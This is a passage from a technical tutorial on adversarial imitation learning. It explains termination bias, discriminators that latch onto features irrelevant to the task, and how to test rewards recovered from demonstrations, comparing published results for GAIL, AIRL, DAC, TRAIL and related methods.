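| Turn back once, then walk to the goal | 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44 |
| Pace between the two cells for ever | 0.69 / (1 − 0.99²) = 34.8 |

Turning back earns no reward, but it lets the agent collect the 0.69 again. Kostrikov and colleagues show that the expert's route would earn more than a route with a single detour only if the reward for the first step were less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for the last. That limit is about 2% of the last step's reward, and here the first step's reward is 63% of it.

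Training the discriminator further does not usually correct this. If the agent never takes the last step, D for that step rises towards 1, and −log(1 − D) rises without limit. But a pacing agent would do better by going to the goal only if the reward for the last step exceeded 34.5, which requires 1 − D to be below about 10⁻¹⁵. Practical implementations cap the reward to keep training stable, usually well below 34.5.

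The same failure appeared on a simulated robot arm. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people in virtual reality as they moved the arm's gripper to one of three blocks or pushed one block up against another. Both tasks should be finished quickly. Given 600 human demonstrations, an agent trained on −log(1 − D) failed completely.

### Learning a reward for the end of an episode

Their remedy, which is part of the algorithm they call Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), is to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. When an episode ends, the agent enters an artificial "absorbing" state and stays there for ever. An extra number in the state description marks it, in the expert's recordings as well as the agent's, so the discriminator can learn a reward for it like any other. The value of the final step becomes

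r(final step) + γ · r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)

With an untrained discriminator and the reward −log(1 − D), falling and staying up now both have a discounted return of 69.3, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Once the discriminator is trained, the agent's preference depends on the expert. The discriminator tends to classify the absorbing state as expert behaviour if the expert always finishes, and as agent behaviour if the expert never falls. DAC adds the absorbing states to the recorded data and has the reinforcement learning algorithm learn their value, because computing it directly from the formula was much less stable.

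DAC quickly learned both robot arm tasks. On the standard locomotion tasks, it needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as GAIL, but this is weak evidence about termination bias because DAC also reuses old experience, which GAIL discards.

The AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), also needs this treatment, even though it can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so nearly every step gets a negative reward and the agent learns to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues report worse policies and unstable training with this reward on tasks that reward survival, unless the absorbing state has a learned reward too.

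### Tasks with more than one way to end

When completing the task is the only way to end an episode, an agent that learns only to end episodes must still complete the task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested what happens when episodes can also end in other ways. They used five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. Only reaching the goal ends these episodes. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the agent crosses a room to a goal, and touching lava also ends the episode.

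The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task. The constant rewards are the ones the agent gets when the discriminator always outputs 1/2.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
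| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The positive reward failed everywhere, with or without training, and its episodes ran to the time limit. The constant negative reward solved Empty perfectly, so a perfect score on Empty with log D is no evidence of imitation. On DoorKey the same comparison is 0.25 against 1.00, and most of that success must come from the demonstrations. On GoToDoor, an agent that only wants to stop will open the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. (The paper's text gives 0.25 for the constant reward here, and its table 0.38.)

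DAC's 0.26 on GoToDoor is also close to what chance would give. In DAC, all endings lead to the same absorbing state. If the expert always finishes, the agent can collect a large reward for being in that state however it got there, and the penalty for one wrong final step may be too small to matter. The experimenters used their own version of DAC, which did not reuse old experience, so the original might have done better.

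Jena and colleagues favour the reward in the last row, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. They argue for it using an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of +R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent that alternates between expert and other actions to avoid finishing gains nothing from the loop and misses the reward for the last step, so it always earns less than the expert. If the other actions earn 0 instead, as with an idealised −log(1 − D), looping earns more than the expert does whenever γ is above about 0.62, and in practice γ is nearly always higher.

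The argument assumes that the agent must take one wrong step for each expert step it repeats. If a single wrong move took the agent back ten steps, it could repeat those ten, gain 9R on each round, and never finish. The experiment is also small, with three random seeds and 20 test episodes for each. The neutral reward's lead over log D on the last three tasks is about two, five and seven episodes out of 60. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a reward of this kind causes problems in tasks that reward survival, and none of the five tasks does.

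### The same bias in published code

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of tiny environments that each test for one fault. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, isolate termination bias. They have the same three states as the corridor and a limit of ten steps. At the middle cell, the agent can go back or end the episode by leaving. Each step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert moves back and forth until time runs out, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert leaves at the first opportunity.

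They ran three public implementations of GAIL, with 15 random seeds each and 500,000 training steps. Two came from the open-source libraries imitation and Stable Baselines, and the third came from code published by Justin Fu, the first author of AIRL. The two library versions matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while Fu's version did the reverse.

The library versions had a positive reward, so their agents paced whatever the expert did. Fu's version had a negative reward, so its agent left whatever the expert did. A lack of data can't explain these failures, because each algorithm received as many steps of expert data as it trained for. The tasks are also easy, with only one decision to learn. The published scores understate the failures because the experimenters cut scores off at −1 to keep the tasks comparable. An agent that paces for all ten steps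 of EarlyTerm− has a normalised return of roughly −3.

A researcher who tested the library versions only on EarlyTerm+ would have seen a perfect score. Testing on both tasks in the pair exposes the bias, because no fixed preference for long or short episodes can succeed on both. As a precaution, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave all six algorithms in their comparison DAC's marker for the absorbing state and separated episodes that really ended from those that ran out of time. Without that distinction, an expert that was still running at the time limit would appear to have chosen to stop.

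In InitShift, another DERAIL task, an agent learns something from the expert and does worse as a result. The environment is a tree in which the agent moves left or right twice and ends at one of four leaves. The expert starts at the root and goes right both times, to the leaf with the highest reward, +2. The learner starts one level down on the left branch, where the expert never goes. From there, going left earns +1, and going right, as the expert did, earns −1.

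The demonstrations contain no information about that choice. Algorithms that learn a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random, because the expert only ever went right and the learned rewards tended to favour going right anywhere. Algorithms with a state-only reward, including a version of AIRL, performed close to random, which is the best one can expect without information. But if the designers had swapped the two leaves on the left, the same tendency to go right would have earned the highest return available to the learner. This would have looked like successful generalisation, even though the agent would have known no more about the left branch.

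### Episodes of fixed length

The simplest way to keep termination bias out of an evaluation is to make every episode equally long. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes the return of a T-step episode by cT. If T is the same for every policy, every return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. A discriminator fixed at 1/2 then gives every agent a return of 693 over 1,000 steps, even one that is on the floor for 980 of them, so agents can learn nothing from this reward.

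The documentation for the imitation library recommends removing termination conditions. People design these conditions by hand for each environment, usually to mark success, as when a car reaches the top of a hill, or failure, as when a pole falls over. The conditions therefore carry a good deal of information about the reward, and the documentation calls evaluations that keep them potentially "deeply misleading". Removing them slows training, because the agent then spends time practising in hopeless situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning ends episodes early to avoid this.

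seals, a collection of environments for testing algorithms that learn rewards or imitate, contains adapted versions of the standard locomotion tasks without such side channels. The table shows the average normalised returns in imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, as of June 2026, over ten runs for each entry. DAgger is a method that can ask the expert what to do in the states the agent reaches.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning | DAgger |
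|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.844 | 0.957 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.963 | 0.627 | 0.923 | 1.017 |
| Hopper | 0.935 | 0.921 | 1.003 | 1.011 |
| Swimmer | 0.845 | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.988 |
| Walker2d | 0.959 | 0.461 | 0.956 | 1.002 |
| Mean | 0.939 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 0.995 |

GAIL's mean of 0.939 can't come from a preference for long episodes, so it learns from the demonstrations on these tasks. Behavioural cloning also learns from them and averages 0.932, a difference too small to mean much. AIRL's lower mean is mostly due to two tasks on which its runs varied a lot. Excluding the best and worst quarter of each algorithm's runs, AIRL averages 0.918 and GAIL 0.957.

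HalfCheetah is one of the usual benchmarks, but survival doesn't help an agent there, because every episode runs for its full length and the reward is mainly for forward speed. With five demonstrations, Arulkumaran and Lillrank got a true return of 11,239 from GAIL and 52 from behavioural cloning. An agent they trained on the true reward for three times as long reached 13,995. They chose the settings by true return, but most of GAIL's score must still come from the demonstrations.

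Variable-length tasks remain common. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) uses episodes that last 1,000 steps or until the agent falls. One of its five tasks is balancing a pole, for which the environment gives one point per step and nothing else, so a constant positive reward is the true reward. Three of the six methods had a perfect score on this task, including MAHALO, which scored 0.29 or less on each of the other four. The paper attributes MAHALO's poor results to the kind of data it needs. MAHALO may have learned to balance the pole by imitation, but an agent trained on a constant positive reward could have got the same score without any demonstrations.

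### The same return by another route

Even with fixed-length episodes, an agent can earn high true reward without having learned from the expert if different behaviours are rewarded equally. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze with two equally long routes to the goal, where the floor on one route has a slight chance of breaking. A cautious expert always avoids that floor. An agent that crosses it will nearly always get the same return, even though the demonstrations may have been meant to teach the agent not to.

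Counting how often the agent takes each route would reveal the difference within a few episodes. Just running more episodes is a poor way to find out, because if the floor breaks once in a thousand crossings, 100 test episodes have a 90% chance of passing without an accident. When nobody knows in advance what to count, a reasonable substitute is the distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations. This distance did well as a proxy for return.

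Monteiro and colleagues report two measures besides return. One is the accuracy of their discriminator, which should be near 50%. The other is the error of a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, which should be low on the expert's recordings. On their four tasks, accuracy was between 49% and 50%, and they conclude that their agent follows the expert's trajectories and also earns the expert's rewards.

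The discriminator's accuracy is weaker evidence of a match than it looks. On one of the four tasks, landing a spacecraft, the agent's normalised return was only 0.81. An agent that matched the expert perfectly would have earned the expert's return, so the discriminator must have missed a difference between them. It was a small network, restricted further by 50% dropout. A more convincing test would train a new discriminator on the finished agent, after checking that this discriminator can recognise an agent known to take the other route.

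Even with a reliable measure of how an agent differs from the expert, an experimenter may not know whether the agent has erred or found something equally good. Gavenski and Rodrigues point out this problem in the common benchmarks, where it is virtually impossible to work out the best behaviour in a given state. In a small maze, one can list all the shortest routes and check whether the agent took one of them.

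How much it matters that an agent learned from the expert depends on what the imitation is for. Someone who wants simulated drivers to test a self-driving car needs them to drive as people do, including the habits that earn no reward. Resemblance also matters when the score leaves out something the expert cared about, as a count of steps leaves out the faulty floor. In both cases, an agent can match the expert's return and still fail at what the imitation was for.

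If someone only wants the task done, an agent succeeds by matching the teacher's return. Gavenski and colleagues take roughly this position in their 2026 paper. They say the aim is not to be as close as possible to the teacher, and they criticise adversarial methods for copying the teacher's behaviour where it no longer suits the situation. Their method uses adversarial training only briefly, at the end. On HalfCheetah, its agent's return was 9,960, compared with the teacher's 9,512, and it would be odd to count that difference against the agent.

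This reply is right about agents, provided that the true reward covers everything the user cares about, but it doesn't extend to algorithms. If a hopper hops as well as the expert, its user has no reason to care whether it learned from the expert. But researchers run benchmarks to find out whether an algorithm will work on the next task, for which nobody has written down a reward. If that task is to finish quickly, an algorithm that succeeded because the reward it gave the agent was always positive will fail, however good the demonstrations are.

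## What has gone wrong when the discriminator is satisfied and the task is not done?

Termination bias can let an agent collect a lot of learned reward without ever finishing the task. If all episodes are equally long and an agent still has a good discriminator score but a poor true return, there are four other likely causes.

A robot arm trained to lift a red block can satisfy the discriminator and still fail at the task for several reasons. The discriminator may be too weak or undertrained to distinguish a gripper closed on the block from one closed just beside it. It may rely on features unrelated to the task, such as the brightness of the picture. The demonstrations may not determine the task: if they all show the red block on the left, they fit "lift the red block" and "lift the block on the left" equally well. Or the arm may depart from the demonstrated behavior rarely but with serious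 consequences, as when it lifts the block correctly 99 times and smashes it into the camera the hundredth.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or undertrained discriminator | Train a new, larger discriminator on the finished agent, and test it on recordings it did not train on | It easily separates the agent from the expert, and the agent improves when it trains against the new discriminator |
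| Irrelevant features | Give the old discriminator new demonstrations, and the opening frames of episodes, before anyone has acted | It classifies the new demonstrations as the agent's, or recognises the expert from the opening frames |
| Demonstrations that leave the task open | Measure true return in the demonstrated situations and in altered ones | High in the first and low in the second, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help |
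| Rare but costly mismatch | Look at the true returns of many single episodes | Most are close to the expert's and a few are terrible |

A failure can have several causes at once, and the tests can mislead. A new discriminator may itself rely on irrelevant features to separate the agent from the expert, so it also needs the check on opening frames.

A rare mismatch hardly affects the discriminator's accuracy. In the road-and-ditch example, even an ideal discriminator was right only 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes about 40,000 independent steps, and neighbouring steps in an episode are not independent. It is easier to sort the agent's steps by the new discriminator's output and look at the lowest, because steps in the ditch get an output near 0. A person then has to judge whether those steps are disasters or harmless detours.

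### Features that have nothing to do with the task

Camera images contain many details irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from such images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Their discriminator received single frames and no actions.

One lifting task included two extra blocks that the robot had no reason to touch. The GAIL discriminators memorised where these blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. The blocks started elsewhere in the agent's episodes, so the discriminators could distinguish the agent from the demonstrations with perfect accuracy, however well it lifted. Behavioural cloning, which has no discriminator, did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

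Training pushes the discriminator towards such features. At first the expert lifts the block and the agent doesn't, so the discriminator can tell them apart by their behaviour. As the agent improves, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, and the discriminator has to rely on whatever differences remain. A robot can't remove all of these because it can't choose where the blocks start, unlike the image generator in a generative adversarial network, which can remove any telltale detail because it controls every pixel.

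Two experiments showed that the block positions caused the failure. In one, the experimenters tested the discriminator on 25 new demonstrations. Its output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 1/2 for the new ones, so it classified an expert's lifting as the agent's. In the other, they started the agent's training episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations. The agent then did much better, even though they evaluated it from ordinary starting positions.

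Strictly speaking, this discriminator wasn't satisfied, because it could identify the agent's frames whatever the agent did. It therefore gave little reward whether the agent succeeded or failed. An agent can satisfy such a discriminator only by reproducing the irrelevant feature. For example, if the human operators always parked the arm in one corner of the picture, an agent might get reward just for staying in that corner.

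The paper's remedy, TRAIL, uses frames in which only irrelevant features can separate the expert from the agent. The first ten frames of each episode work well, because neither has done much yet. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of a balanced sample of these frames correctly, the algorithm subtracts their loss:

discriminator loss = L(all frames) − L(early frames)

where L is the usual cross-entropy. Training then makes the discriminator unlearn whatever it was using to separate the early frames. General restrictions such as a smaller network can't target irrelevant features in this way, because the discriminator still has to locate the red block to judge whether the robot has lifted it.

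The environment gives 1 point for every step in which the task is solved, and an episode has 200 steps, so the scores below are average rewards out of 200, not success rates. They are the best results within the first 12 hours of training. Both versions end the agent's episodes early when the discriminator's score stays high, which keeps most successes out of the agent's data.

| Lifting task | Data augmentation | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
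|---|---|---|---|
| No extra blocks | Yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| No extra blocks | No | about 115 | about 165 |
| Two extra blocks | Yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Two extra blocks | No | about 5 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, the agent failed without the constraint and lifted almost perfectly with it, but only when training also used data augmentation, meaning randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured copies of the images. Without extra blocks, augmentation alone was enough. On four tasks with no deliberate distractions, TRAIL performed as well as the human demonstrators, while the version without the constraint failed completely at one of the four, block insertion.

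Testing the discriminator on new demonstrations can't reveal every irrelevant feature it relies on. In a further experiment, the expert's gripper had a different colour from the agent's. A new demonstration would show the expert's gripper again, so the discriminator would still classify it correctly. The opening frames reveal the problem, because a discriminator that relies on gripper colour can already tell the expert's from the agent's. TRAIL solved this task too, and the unconstrained version got worse.

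Żołna and colleagues also tried replacing the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. On lifting without extra blocks, the agent still got about half of TRAIL's reward, probably because the learning algorithm keeps the demonstrations in its memory and can learn from them which situations to aim for. With the extra blocks, the agent averaged less than 5. A moderate score on the easier task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator gave the agent useful information about its own behaviour.

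### Successes labelled as failures

In the opposite case, the agent succeeds but earns little reward. GAIL labels all the agent's data as non-expert, including its successful episodes. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) call these episodes false negatives in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* and argue that their reward can fall as low as that of failed episodes.

The labels alone would shrink the advantage of succeeding as the agent improves, but would not eliminate it. Suppose the expert always succeeds, the agent succeeds in a share p of its episodes, and their successes look the same. An ideal discriminator then outputs 1/(1 + p) for a success and 0 for a failure. With the reward −log(1 − D), the reward for a success is 4.6 when p is 1%, 1.1 when p is 50% and 0.69 when the agent always succeeds, while the reward for a failure is always 0. For the advantage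 to vanish, the discriminator must also detect something in the expert's recordings that the agent's successes lack, such as a memorised set of block positions.

The experiments use BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". The discriminator receives the instruction and the whole episode, and the agent gets its reward only at the end. To measure the damage, the experimenters used the environment's true reward to remove successful episodes from the agent's data before training the discriminator on it. The agent never received the true reward.

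This filter is only a diagnostic, because applying it requires the true reward. The proposed remedy is to swap instructions. An episode in which the agent correctly goes to the yellow key becomes a failure if we change its instruction to "go to the red ball". The discriminator trains on expert episodes with the right instructions and agent episodes with wrong ones, so very few of its negative examples are successes.

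Swapping instructions creates a loophole, because a wrong instruction is sometimes obvious from the start, for example when it mentions a red ball and there is none in the room. A second discriminator therefore learns to distinguish complete demonstrations from truncated ones, and the agent receives the average of the two rewards.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. "All" is the number of demonstrations behavioural cloning needed to solve each task: 125,000 for going to an object, 354,000 for picking one up by its location, and 250,000 for putting one object next to another.

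| Method | Go to: 1/64 | Go to: all | Pick up: 1/64 | Pick up: all | Put next to: 1/64 | Put next to: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3 | 99.9 | 65.2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 99.9 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 98.7 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 26.9 | 94.9 |
| GAIL with successes filtered out | 99.5 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 66.7 | 97.4 |
| Swapped instructions and second discriminator | 98.9 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

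With few demonstrations, filtering out the successes greatly improved GAIL, so false negatives were hurting it. But on the hardest task the remedy did much better than the filter, even though the filter uses the true reward, so false negatives can't have been the only problem there. Swapped instructions probably also help by making the discriminator check whether the behaviour fits the instruction.

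The remedy needs a task with several possible goals. For a task with only one goal, "go to the red ball", Żołna and colleagues trained on the wider task of going to any object and tested on the red ball alone. With the smallest set of demonstrations, their method scored 98.9%, compared with 78.5% for GAIL.

One of their variants had an undertrained discriminator, which learned only from the expert's episodes, with right and wrong instructions, and never from the agent's. This removes false negatives completely, but the discriminator cannot correct its errors on behaviour that the expert never shows. On the hardest task with all the demonstrations, the agent succeeded only 53.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for GAIL, apparently because it exploited such errors. Adding the second discriminator raised the success rate to 99.6%. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the agent reached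 97.9% without the second discriminator when given an eighth of the demonstrations, and two bad runs out of three could explain the difference.

### What the demonstrations leave open

The demonstrations fit several tasks. This doesn't matter as long as the agent matches the expert's occupancy, but it does once the agent reaches situations the demonstrations don't cover, because the tasks call for different behaviour there.

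*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) measures this. A small robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace with coloured blocks and goal regions. Its eight tasks include pushing a block into the opposite corner, arranging the blocks in a line and sorting them by colour. All demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement. The experimenters then test the agent on versions that each change one aspect, such as the layout, the colours or the shapes of the blocks. Scores run from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstrator. Every version of a task has the same episode length, which rules out termination bias.

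With ten demonstrations per task, the average scores were:

| Method | As demonstrated | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

These averages pool tasks of very different difficulty, and some tasks lack some of the versions, so small differences mean little. The drop for new layouts is much too large to be explained that way. In one task, the robot has to push out the only block whose colour doesn't match its goal region. The agent drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. That arc solves the task in the demonstrated arrangement, so testing the agent in that arrangement could not show whether it looks for the odd block or has learned a fixed movement.

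Whether the demonstrations are to blame is debatable. Toyer and colleagues chose the arrangements so that a person watching a few demonstrations could work out the goal well enough to solve the altered versions. A person assumes that a block's exact position is unlikely to matter, but a network lacks that assumption unless somebody builds it in. So whether demonstrations determine a task depends partly on what the learner already assumes.

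The results for GAIL support this. A camera that follows the robot keeps it at the same place in the picture, which makes it easier to treat positions as relative to the robot. GAIL scored 0.22 on new layouts with this camera and 0.03 with a fixed one. Some agents with the moving camera learned to turn until the goal region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works from almost anywhere.

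The gap between new colours and new shapes is harder to interpret. Colour matters to the goal in more of the tasks than shape does, so new colours more often require new behaviour. But agents also froze or went the wrong way when a block merely had an unfamiliar colour. Such an agent may have the right goal in some sense but a network that doesn't process the new image correctly. A low score on an altered version is consistent with either explanation, so someone has to watch the agent or test it on a version where the colour is new but the required movements are the same.

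### Rewards that fit the demonstrations and fail the task

The same problem affects learned rewards. Zhou and Li (2023) argue in *PAGAR* that a policy can be optimal under the reward that best fits the demonstrations and still fail the task.

They define a task as a rule that classifies every policy as a success or a failure, for example "reach the target with a probability above 90%". A reward is aligned with the task if all policies with a high enough return under it succeed and all policies with a low enough return fail. Policies in between may succeed or fail. If even the reward's best policy fails, the reward is misaligned. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition, in which every acceptable policy must have a higher return than every unacceptable one.

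The earlier paper gives an example with a single decision. A policy succeeds if it visits each of two places, call them A and B, with a probability of at least one half. Going left leads to B and never to A. Going right leads to A, and from there to B about 25% of the time. A policy that goes right with probability p therefore visits A with probability p and B with probability 1 − 0.752p, so it succeeds if p is between 0.5 and about 0.66. (The paper's main text gives an upper limit of 0.70, but the derivation in its appendix gives 0.66.)

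The learned reward can be any weighted average of two rewards, one that gives 1 for each step at A and one that gives 1 for reaching B. The best fit to the demonstrations puts all the weight on the reward for A. The best policy under that reward always goes right, so it misses B three times out of four.

Zhou and Li's alternative is to keep every reward that fits the demonstrations well enough. The fit of a reward is the expert's return under it minus the highest return that any policy could get, with an adjustment for randomness in some versions. The candidate set contains all rewards whose fit is at least some threshold δ. A policy's regret under a candidate r is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that candidate:

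regret(π, r) = max U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

where U_r(π) is the expected return of π under r, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The aim is to find the policy whose largest regret over the candidate set is as small as possible.

A simplified calculation that ignores discounting shows how this helps in the example. Suppose the set includes every reward from one for A alone to one for B alone. A visit to A lasts about 1.25 steps, so the regret is 1.25 · (1 − p) under the reward for A and 0.752p under the reward for B. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.62. This policy visits A 62% of the time and B 53% of the time, so it succeeds.

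In larger environments, nobody can go through the whole set, so the algorithm trains two policies and a reward in turn:

1. Train one policy, the antagonist, to get as much as possible of the current reward. It stands in for the best policy.
2. Train the other, the protagonist, on the same reward, using the antagonist's experience as well as its own. This is the policy to keep.
3. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if the reward no longer fits the demonstrations well enough. Then go back to the start.

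Zhou and Li combined this scheme with GAIL and with VAIL, a variant of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use. In two grid worlds, one with a locked door and one with a wall to cross, the combinations learned good policies from ten demonstrations with less experience than GAIL and VAIL alone. They also did better when the demonstrations came from a room with one wall and the agent had to learn in rooms with more walls.

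On simulated locomotion, the scheme mostly reached the same return with less training. When agents learned only from recorded data, adding it to an existing algorithm raised the score from 80.8 to 92.9 on HalfCheetah and from 113 to 121 on the ant, and left the two-legged walker at 108.4. These are averages over four runs, and the original algorithm's HalfCheetah results varied widely. The comparisons show that the scheme helps, but not that correcting misaligned rewards is the reason, because it also trains a second policy and uses that policy's experience, which could speed up learning by itself.

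The guarantees hold only if the candidate set contains an aligned reward and some policy does well under every candidate, including the misaligned ones. No policy can do this if the set contains both a reward and its exact opposite, because doing well under one means doing badly under the other. Requiring every candidate to fit the demonstrations is meant to rule out such sets, since the expert then does fairly well under all the candidates.

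The worked example doesn't meet the first condition. Under any weighted average of the two rewards, a policy's return is linear in p, so the best policy always goes right or always goes left, unless all policies tie. Both policies fail, so none of the rewards is aligned by Zhou and Li's definition. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds because it is a compromise between A and B, and the guarantee doesn't explain why that compromise should be right.

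The compromise also depends on the scale of the rewards, even though doubling a reward adds no information about what the expert wanted. If the reward for B were 2 instead of 1, the best policy under that reward would be the same, but regret under it would double. The two regrets would then be equal at p = 0.45, and the policy would fail because it visits A too rarely.

The threshold δ is also hard to choose. In the example, the best fit is about 2.8, and the scheme succeeds only once δ is below about 1.1 or 1.2, depending on the part of the paper. A higher threshold keeps the set too close to the misaligned reward, while a very low one admits rewards that have little to do with the demonstrations. The later paper recommends starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy does. That requires a way to tell whether the policy does the task, which the demonstrations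 were supposed to make unnecessary.

These objections concern the remedy. The example still shows that the reward which best fits the demonstrations can have an optimal policy that fails the task. This matters most when someone reuses the reward to train a new agent, because no discriminator then compares that agent with the expert.

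## How is a recovered reward tested by retraining an agent under changed dynamics?

A transfer test shows what a new agent learns from a recovered reward without correction from a discriminator. Because the dynamics have changed, the agent can't succeed by repeating the expert's actions.

### The procedure

1. Learn a reward from the expert's demonstrations in the training environment, using AIRL or a similar algorithm.
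2. Freeze it. With AIRL, this means keeping only g.
3. Change the dynamics, for example by moving a wall, and leave the true reward as it was.
4. Train a new agent in the changed environment, with the frozen reward as its only reward.
5. Measure the new agent's true return and compare it with three references.

| Reference | How to get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Train an agent on the true reward in the changed environment | How much return is achievable there |
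| Random policy | Act at random in the changed environment | How much return takes no learning at all |
| Old policy | Run the imitator from the training environment, unchanged | Whether the change called for new behaviour |

If the old policy does nearly as well as the oracle, the change was too small to test the reward. If the oracle barely beats the random policy, no reward could have passed the test. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used all three for comparison, with a policy trained by behavioural cloning as the old policy.

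The last version of a learned reward may not be the best one to freeze. Late in training, the agent behaves much like the expert, so the discriminator receives few examples of worse behavior, and the penalties that steered the agent away from its early mistakes can fade. But a new agent starts by making those mistakes again. Fu and colleagues noticed this problem and trained the discriminator on the agent's data from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. Zhang and colleagues froze AIRL's reward at six points late in training, five of them chosen at random, and found that new agents did consistently well with all six.

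A new agent may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the change in dynamics. A retraining control tests whether the frozen reward can train an agent from scratch by using it to train a new one in the original environment.

Some papers use "transfer" to mean running the old policy in a new environment. In the maze experiments of *oIRL* (2020), the agent learned to cross a lava field through a gap in the middle, and the experimenters then ran the same policy in a room with the gap on the right. AIRL's policy averaged 0.64 in one set of mazes and 0.11 in another, compared with 1.00 for an agent trained on the true reward. These scores don't measure the quality of AIRL's reward, because no agent was retrained on it in the new room.

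### Why a reward for actions fails when a wall moves

A small maze can show the problem. From the start cell, the agent can go left to a cell L or right to a cell R. In either cell it can push forward or go back. In the training maze, pushing forward at L leads to the goal, while pushing forward at R hits a wall and leaves the agent where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

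The value V of a cell is the highest discounted return the agent can get starting from that cell. V(L) is 1, because the goal is one step away, and V(start) is 0.9. From R the agent first has to go back to the start, so V(R) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Suppose AIRL has learned an action-dependent reward equal to the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The middle column gives its values. The last column applies the same formula, with the same V, after the experimenter blocks L and opens R.

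| Step | Advantage in the training maze | Same formula after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Left from the start | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Forward at L | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Right from the start | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| Forward at R | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 |
| Back from L | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Back from R | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |

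The reward in the middle column works in the original maze. No step has a reward above 0, and going left and then forward gives a total of 0, so a new agent learns the expert's route and a retraining control would not reveal a problem.

After the change, an agent trained on the frozen reward still receives the values in the middle column. If it goes left and pushes against the wall forever, its total reward is 0. If it heads for the goal, it receives −0.171 for going right and 0.9 × (−0.081) for the next step, for a total of −0.244. The agent therefore pushes against the wall and gets a true return of 0, while an oracle would get 0.9.

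The last column shows that shaping alone doesn't cause the failure. With those numbers, pushing at the wall forever totals −0.9 and the route to the goal totals 0, so the agent would go to the goal. The frozen reward fails because it gives each action the value the formula produced before the dynamics changed. The 0 for "forward at L" includes the 1 for entering the goal, but that action no longer enters the goal.

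AIRL's shaping term doesn't have this problem, because h takes the state that the agent reaches. But if g may depend on the action, it can absorb the shaping. In the training maze, each action from a given cell always leads to the same next cell, so both ways of dividing the reward fit the demonstrations equally well. A state-only g avoids this, because it has only one number for each cell. If it gives 1 for being at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a new agent in the changed maze earns 0.9² = 0.81 by going right and nothing by pushing at the wall, so it goes right.

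### Fu and colleagues' three experiments

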